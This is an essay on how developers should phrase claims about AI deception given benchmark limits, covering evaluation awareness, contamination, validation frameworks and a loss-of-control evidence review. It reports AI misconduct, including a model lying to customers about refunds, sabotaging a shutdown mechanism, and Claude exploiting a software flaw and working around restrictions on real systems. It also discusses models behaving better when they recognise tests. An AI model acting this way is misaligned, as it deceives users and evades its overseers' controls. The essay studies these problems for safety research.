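Before Apollo Research placed little weight on the low rates of misbehaviour it measured for Astra, it had run into the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo says it received an early version of the model on 24 January and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These would have taken a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the statement, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

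The tests gave some evidence that the model doesn't misbehave badly when it recognises that it is being tested. That probably wasn't the main worry, so Apollo's caution seems reasonable. The UK institute found that an early version of the same model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenarios. A developer therefore can't assume that a low rate in someone else's test will hold in her own.

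### Recognition that models don't mention

Some researchers look for recognition in a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best-performing layer, the probe distinguished MASK honesty benchmark items from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered each of 1,000 MASK items three times, a judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

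The probes also didn't predict which items would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation was always below 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models it was no stronger than a random probe would give. The models may recognise tests without mentioning them, or the probes may partly detect differences between MASK items and ordinary requests that are unrelated to suspicion, such as format.

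To find out whether such methods work, researchers need a model that is known to recognise tests and shows when it does. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other ways of reading internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. They had built these tools on the original model, so changes from the extra training might explain part of the failure. Even so, a negative probe result is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

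Recognition also varied between benchmarks. When the instructions identified the model as one that uses the sign, it printed the sign for 99.7% of MMLU exam questions but 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It also printed the sign in 14.8% of real conversations. If the sign is accurate, a can be close to 1 for one benchmark and close to 0 for another, and c isn't always zero.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

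A high value of *a* makes a clean score misleading only if recognition changes what the model does. Evidence on whether it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another, by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar changes had small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

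Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The testing company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise profit, and found that the model lied to customers about refunds. If the model took the customers for characters in a game, we can't assume that it would lie to real people.

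### Ways to reduce the problem

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. If the developer's rewritten scenarios reduced a from 0.9 to 0.5, another 500 clean answers would give a bound of 1.2% instead of 6%. But the developer can't easily disguise a temptation that rarely occurs in real life. Some ways of making scenarios realistic may also hide the problem. In the UK institute's simulation, the model running the scenario could go back and try a different approach when the assistant voiced suspicion. This can favour versions in which the assistant notices the test but doesn't mention it, though Souly and colleagues expect the effect to be small with current models.

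Measuring recognition on the developer's own scenarios would let her estimate *a* and show which templates look most artificial. If she could tell exactly which answers came from unrecognised scenarios, she could calculate a bound from those alone. With 50 such answers, the bound would be about 5.8%. In practice, she would have to rely on the model's statements or on unproven probes to identify those answers, and she would still need evidence about how recognition affects the model's answers.

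A more direct approach is to reduce recognition inside the model. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6's internal activity on prompts that described a test and prompts that didn't. It found four patterns of difference and suppressed each one while the model worked through various scenarios. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions, with a smaller effect on unprompted deception of users. When the instructions asked the model to mislead users subtly, its rate of cooperation stayed close to zero whichever pattern Anthropic suppressed.

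This is some evidence that the model's good results on deception didn't depend on recognising the tests, but Anthropic hadn't fully removed that recognition. In a blackmail scenario, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, but a method for reading its internal activity still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious in real use.

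*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that suppressing smaller models' awareness of being tested and editing the prompts changed the models' behaviour about 71% of the time on 200 prompts that they strongly associated with tests. However, editing a prompt can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises a test.

Tests that rerun records of real use are less artificial. Anthropic reran 9,000 randomly chosen requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, and found no sabotage by Opus 4.6. If the requests were independent and Anthropic would have caught every case, the 95% upper bound on the sabotage rate is about 1 in 3,000 requests. But ordinary requests rarely give a model a reason to sabotage anything. If only 1 in 100 did, the test included 90 such requests, and the upper bound for those is about 1 in 30.

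Rerunning old conversations doesn't remove every sign of a test either. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, but the identity of the original model still affected how realistic the conversations seemed. The developer could instead examine what her model did in real conversations after a limited release. Those conversations aren't tests, so she wouldn't have to correct for a. But she would first have to accept some risk to users, and her judge would have to recognise deception without already knowing the facts of each case.

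### Test material in the training data

A model can also pass a test because of contamination, which means that the scenarios, or discussions of them, were in its training data. The model may have learned the expected answer, so it doesn't need to suspect that it is being tested or have any motive to hide its behaviour. If a share k of the scenarios are contaminated, the bound for the others is again 0.6% / (1 − k).

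Anthropic has found traces of a published experiment in its models. In the experiment, a fictional partner called Jones Foods wanted the model to play down concerns about animal welfare. When asked about animal welfare in the experiment's format, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods' instructions, although they weren't in the prompt. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally did this too, but always rejected the instructions.

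The final version of Opus 4.6 did this far less often, but Anthropic still found associations in the model's internal activity with Jones Foods and December 2024, when the experiment was published. A good answer to this scenario is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to unfamiliar ones. A bad answer can also mislead. Anthropic implies that Opus 4 sometimes followed the instructions it had imagined, and a critic who counted this as a response to the prompt would be measuring an effect of the training data.

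Learning about tests in general may have a similar effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues which suggests that models with knowledge of evaluations from their training may score as safer even if they never mention being tested. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 treats contamination as a separate question in its alignment assessment, in a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". (Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.)

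The invented developer could easily contaminate her own test. If her staff corrected the old model's four deceptive answers and trained the new model on them, it would probably pass those scenarios even if it had become no more honest elsewhere. To check for this, she could keep 10 of her 50 templates out of all training data and publications. Holding back one variant of each template wouldn't be enough, because the model could learn the answer from the other nine.

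If the new model deceived more often on the ten unseen templates than on the other 40, contamination would be a likely explanation, provided the two groups were equally difficult. If it gave 100 clean answers on the unseen templates, her upper bound on its deception rate from those answers alone would be about 3%, or higher if the answers were not independent. New templates would reduce the risk of contamination, but the model might still recognise them as tests.

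## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

The invented developer has many reasons to doubt that her 500 clean answers justify the claim "The new model does not deceive users", but she still has to write something in her system card. Official guidance gives her little help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the institute's draft guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network that includes national AI safety institutes, excludes the interpretation of results.

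Educational testing has a method for this step, called argument-based validation, which is associated with the measurement specialist Michael Kane. On this approach, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. People draw an inference from a score, and the inference is valid to the extent that its assumptions hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

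M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for the assumptions, and I for the inferred conclusion. The scores and assumptions together should imply the conclusion, and if they don't, an assumption is missing.

### Writing out the chain

In this method, the developer states the inference she wants to draw, lists the conditions under which it would be valid, looks for evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to fit what she finds. She then repeats the steps with the narrower inference.

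Her original sentence depends on four links:

1. **From the judge's marks to the answers.** The judge marked no answers as deceptive, so none were. This assumes that the judge recognises deception. To look for evidence against it, she can have people reread the answers and run the judge on a model trained to lie.
2. **From these answers to similar scenarios.** This assumes that the 50 templates are typical of what her staff might have written. New templates from people who haven't seen the old ones could show otherwise.
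3. **From similar scenarios to real conversations.** This assumes that users create much the same temptations, and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. She can check transcripts of real use against the records of what the model did.
4. **From real conversations to what the model is like.** This assumes that the model is honest because of some stable tendency and not because it had few opportunities to deceive. She can vary what the model stands to gain from a false answer and see whether it stays honest.

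Writing the links out shows where more work would help. Another 5,000 scenarios from new templates would strengthen the second link but not the third. Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't make up for weakness in another.

### How far the claim goes beyond the test

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider how far a claim goes beyond what was measured. They distinguish criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which cannot. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions is about a criterion, and is a fairly small step from that result. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is about a construct, and needs much stronger evidence because human reasoning also involves abilities such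 as common sense, which olympiad problems barely test.

An evaluator can ask whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct, whether it concerns the same property that the test measured, and whether the evidence supports it directly or only through another construct. The last question is useful to a developer who argues that her model scored well, so it is honest, so it won't mislead customers about refunds. She needs one justification for calling the model honest and another for expecting that honesty to extend to refunds. A test on refund conversations would support her conclusion without relying on a claim about honesty.

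Salaudeen and colleagues also argue against discarding a benchmark just because it doesn't support the broadest claim based on it. For example, Olympiad results can be good evidence of a model's ability in textbook algebra even if they are poor evidence of general reasoning.

For the statistical part of the chain, Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make a benchmark score a good estimate of performance on new items. The test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough items. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Some dependence between the model and the test data may be tolerable, though the developer may then need a much larger sample. The invented test breaks the second condition because its scenarios come in families of ten and so are not independent draws.

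One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers built models to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly, and some researchers asked whether such outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that researchers can conclude this only after ruling out other explanations, such as too small a sample or missing information about the young people. Similarly, the developer whose test found no deception can conclude that there was none only after ruling out other reasons why a test might miss it.

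### Sound studies that don't join up

An argument can fail even if each of its steps has good evidence. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that developers and their customers often assemble an argument from separate studies, and that the conclusion of one study may not be the starting point of the next.

Suppose the developer's product includes human reviewers, and an earlier study found that they catch 90% of the errors in the old model's summaries. She multiplies the 0.6% bound by the 10% of errors that reviewers miss and announces that at most 0.06% of answers will deceive a customer. Even if both studies are flawless, her claim doesn't follow, because the earlier study measured how well reviewers catch an old model's careless errors, and she needs to know how well they catch a new model's deception. If they catch only 20% of deceptive answers, her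 figure should be 0.48%.

Reynolds recommends comparing five things whenever an argument combines two studies: the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here the object and the outcome don't match, and the population probably doesn't either. To connect the studies, the developer could show the reviewers answers from her model trained to lie and count how many lies they catch.

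Reynolds gives a real example from legal research, where vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds also warns that two pieces of evidence may not be independent. For instance, if the developer's judge model comes from the same family as the model it grades, both may miss the same errors.

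Reynolds concedes that Kane's method can already cover this, since an analyst could list each join as another assumption. The comparison is still a useful checklist because it helps analysts catch gaps that a shared word such as "errors" can hide.

### What each claim needs

The table applies these ideas to five claims the developer might make.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would count against it | What the invented test provides |
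|---|---|---|---|
| "Our judge found no failures in this test" | The scenarios, scoring rule, model version, settings and exact counts | An error in the records | Everything needed |
| "It deceives in fewer than 1 in 100 scenarios like these" | Enough separate templates, the judge's measured error rates and an estimate of how often the model recognises the test | Failures on new templates, or lies that the judge missed | A bound of 0.6%, before any corrections |
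| "It deceives less often than its predecessor" | The same scenarios for both models, a statistical test chosen in advance, and evidence that the judge and the scenarios work equally well for both | A judge that misses more of the new model's lies, or a new model that recognises more tests | 0 failures against 4, which could be chance |
| "It rarely deceives users in deployment" | A random sample of real conversations checked against the facts, or tests of the whole product with a defensible assumption linking them to use | Confirmed deceptions in use | No direct evidence |
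| "It has no disposition to deceive" | Tests that vary the incentive to deceive, experiments on the suspected causes, and evidence from training and from the model's internal activity | Deception that appears when the incentive does | Answers under temptation, with nothing to compare them to |

The rows are only roughly in order of difficulty. For instance, a developer who samples real conversations can support the claim about deployment without a benchmark.

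Kaur ranks claims about a single rate more finely. Any number of clean answers supports an upper bound, however loose. Suppose the developer worries about a failure rate of 1% and would accept 0.5%. She needs 138 clean answers to halve the odds of the 1% rate against the 0.5% rate, and 458 to cut them tenfold. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 against half that, she needs about ten times as many. If her 500 answers were independent, they would therefore support the tenfold claim for 1%, but only an upper bound for 1 in 1,000.

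Kaur argues that a laboratory in that last position should publish the bound instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs. Publishing both would be better, because readers who disagree with the assumptions can recalculate the bound from the counts.

### Three kinds of evidence

Gupta and colleagues sort claims by the kind of evidence behind them. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate, in a particular setting and according to a particular judge. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect that matters for safety, such as leaving people with false beliefs. Getting this evidence usually requires studying people, not just asking another model to judge. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens. To get it, researchers have to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

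The invented test provides only behavioural evidence. Nobody checked whether the four answers the judge marked as deceptive would have misled a real user, and nobody knows why the old model gave them, so "the old model deceives its users" is also too strong. Once people have confirmed the judge's marks, a critic could write that the old model gave deceptive answers in 4 of 500 scenarios designed to elicit deception.

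Researchers have had to scale back some claims that misbehaviour is present. In one study that Gupta and colleagues discuss, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown, and the researchers described this as self-preservation. Later investigators traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The claim that the models interfered with the mechanism still holds.

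As an example of causal evidence, Gupta and colleagues cite work on why models refuse harmful requests. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to control refusal in several open models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, but their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A comparable result for honesty could support predictions about untested situations, at least where the same mechanism operates.

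### Where the schemes disagree

Kaur ranks claims by how much evidence they need, so a developer can support a stronger claim by collecting more clean answers or using a more discriminating test. Gupta and colleagues deny that their three levels form a hierarchy. Researchers might discover what causes a behaviour without showing that the behaviour harms anyone, and no number of clean answers can turn behavioural evidence into causal evidence. I think Kaur's ranking suits claims about rates and the three levels suit claims about dispositions. A developer who uses only Kaur's ranking might conclude that a very large benchmark could show what dispositions her model has.

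The schemes also differ over constructs. Reynolds reports that Freiesleben has since argued that listing inferences and assumptions isn't enough to give a construct such as "reasoning" a meaning. He thinks researchers need a theory of how the construct relates to other things, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed. By the same argument, the developer could list every assumption behind "the model is honest" and still not know what would make the sentence true. Reynolds avoids the problem by making no claims about constructs, which is also the safer course for most system cards.

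Behavioural tests must be combined with other evidence when the failure rate that matters is too low to measure with any feasible sample, when the model recognises nearly all the tests as tests, or when the claim is about what causes the model's behaviour. All three conditions usually apply to a claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe.

### The sentence the invented test supports

The developer can now combine her corrections. She hasn't measured any of the three values below, so they are **assumed values**, chosen for illustration.

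- The correlation between variants of a template is 0.5. This cuts 500 scenarios to the equivalent of 91 and raises the bound from 0.6% to 3.24%.
- The judge catches half of all deceptive answers, which doubles the bound to about 6.5%.
- The model recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and never deceives in those, which multiplies the bound by ten.

upper bound = 3.24% / (0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 65%

This is a worst case, not an estimate, and it applies to similar scenarios that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

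The 65% is also rough. The beta-binomial model, which starts from 2.0%, gives about 40%. Both figures assume that the failures the judge can still detect are as clustered as before. If recognition and the judge's mistakes both affect scenarios at random, those failures are more scattered and the beta-binomial bound is about 13%. If they affect whole templates at a time, she has no bound. Each template would then have a 5% chance of being both unrecognised and readable to the judge, so even a model that lied in every unrecognised scenario would have about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of a clean record.

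Her evidence supports something like this:

> Our staff wrote 500 scenarios from 50 templates. In one run, our judge marked none of the new model's answers as deceptive and 4 of its predecessor's, a difference that could be due to chance. We have not measured how much deception the judge misses or how often the model recognises these scenarios as tests. Under unfavourable assumptions, the model could still be deceptive in up to about 65% of similar scenarios that it does not recognise as tests. We draw no conclusion from this result about ordinary use.

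This claim is weak, but she can strengthen it by measuring what she has assumed. If she found that the correlation was 0.1, that the judge caught three quarters of deceptive answers and that the model recognised half the scenarios, the beta-binomial bound would be a little over 2%, and she could write "fewer than 1 in 40 such scenarios". Most of that improvement comes from the lower recognition rate, so she should probably pay for realistic scenarios before a better judge.

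### One published claim, link by link

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives its overall assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and refers readers to a separate document for the argument. The claim is about harm in the world, so no benchmark could establish it alone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, which is close to what Kane recommends. It also lists the argument's limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

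Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this judgement on its alignment assessment of the models, its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, and the way it trained the models in question.

Taken separately, these reasons lead Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. As an invented example, suppose that hidden misalignment starts out as likely as not, and that each reason cuts the odds to a third. Four independent reasons would reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four depended on the same flawed way of detecting misalignment, together they might reduce it no more than one reason would, to 25%. The real case is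 probably somewhere in between, since the judgement that earlier models were well aligned presumably relied partly on similar tests.

Anthropic relies most on evidence beyond benchmarks for the next link, **from misalignment to catastrophe**. A misaligned model could do serious harm only if it got past Anthropic's defences, which include monitoring of internal use, sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some actions. Anthropic also tested some of its monitoring, and these tests work like a positive control for the defences. It judges these measures "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both hidden and pervasive.

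The *Risk Report* dates from August and deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2, whereas Opus 5.5 came out in late September. In Reynolds's terms, the object and the period have changed, so extending the argument to Opus 5.5 requires further evidence. There is some evidence for doing so, since Opus 5.5 did far better than Mythos 5 in the sandbox test and had Anthropic's best scores to date on the automated behavioural audit. But both results come from tests, so they are less reassuring if Opus 5.5 recognises tests more often than Mythos 5 did.

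A reader can't tell what probability Anthropic means when it calls the risk from misalignment "low", or what evidence would make it choose "moderate". The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is also low for the later Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic's assessments of risk categories come down to "vibes". For example, he wants Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed its threshold for biological weapons. The same request would be reasonable for misalignment.

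In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. More evidence of this kind has appeared since the Opus 5.5 card. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

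These cases show that Claude takes some unintended actions on real systems and that Anthropic can catch some of them outside its benchmarks. They don't show how many Anthropic missed. Because the actions were far from catastrophic, they are stronger evidence against a claim that Claude stays within its limits than against a claim that catastrophic risk is low.

Anthropic's sentence is defensible as a judgement, and most of the rewording it needs is about its basis:

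> We judge the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 to be low, but we have not measured it. To reach this judgement, we extended an analysis of earlier models to Opus 5.5 using its test results. The judgement also depends on our monitoring and containment working as we expect. It is too optimistic if the model recognises tests, or conceals its abilities, more than we believe.

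Anthropic should also add the result that would make it raise the rating, which nobody outside the company can supply.

### A review of the evidence for loss of control

The wording of claims that AI systems are dangerous also needs to match the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to 19 studies. The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It covers eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a system's ability to copy itself.

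Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right property (construct validity), covered all of it (content validity) and applied outside the experiment (external validity). Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", decided by majority. If any rating was "insufficient", the study's evidence counted as "speculative". Otherwise, the property counted as "highly plausible" if most ratings were "reasonable", and "weakly plausible" if most were "proceed with caution". For evidence against a property, the labels were "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible".

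None of the eight properties reached "highly plausible", and no study was rated above "caution" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments. Four were weakly plausible, two were speculative and one was weakly implausible. Most of the studies prompted or strongly steered the model towards deception, so they show more about how models behave under those conditions than about how they behave without them. When Uuk and colleagues considered how other raters might have scored the studies, the verdict on deception stayed at "weakly plausible" with a stricter rater but could rise to "highly plausible" with a more lenient one.

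The verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was much less stable. It was "weakly implausible" in the main analysis but ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on the rater. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and some 2026 models are considerably better at recognising tests, which is one part of situational awareness. Anyone who quotes the verdict should include the date.

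The labels also lose information. A study that found deception in an artificial setting can get the same "speculative" label as one that found none, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge. Reynolds opposes combining such results into one score, because a solid estimate, a refuted assumption and an unanswered question aren't different amounts of the same thing. Policymakers who have to compare eight properties may still want a label. The review publishes the ratings behind its labels, so readers who disagree with its rules for combining them can use different ones.

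For the most dangerous properties, it may be impossible to get better evidence. The most realistic test of whether a system would escape is to give it a real chance to escape, and no responsible researcher would do that. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't hold every kind of risk to the same standard of evidence.

### Does careful wording leave anything to act on?

A minister or company director who has to decide whether to allow a release might object that such careful wording makes every claim useless. To them, "compatible with deception in up to 65% of unrecognised scenarios" sounds like a refusal to answer.

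But the careful sentence helps her see which decision the evidence can support and what further evidence would change that decision. The developer's result doesn't justify a general release to people who will rely on the model's reports of its own work. It might justify a trial with a few hundred volunteers who know the risks, which she would have had no reason to hold if the sentence had been "The new model does not deceive users". If people then checked 300 tempting conversations from different users against the records of what the model had done, and found no deception, the 95% upper bound on the rate of deception in such conversations would be about 1%, without any correction for the model recognising tests.

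The evidence needed for a decision also depends on the consequences of getting the decision wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or disclosure, that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use, and that safety arguments require causal evidence if they must hold in unfamiliar conditions. Uuk and colleagues similarly treat weak evidence of a catastrophic risk as a reason to look for better evidence.

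Competition is a more serious difficulty, because a developer who publishes a bound of 65% will look worse than a rival who ran the same test and wrote "no deception found". Careful wording therefore works best when everyone has to report the same things. Kaur's proposed template includes the unit of counting, the exact number of failures, the correlation within families of prompts and the detection rate on a positive control. She argues that completing it is mostly a matter of reporting, though a developer who has never run a positive control would have to run one. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.
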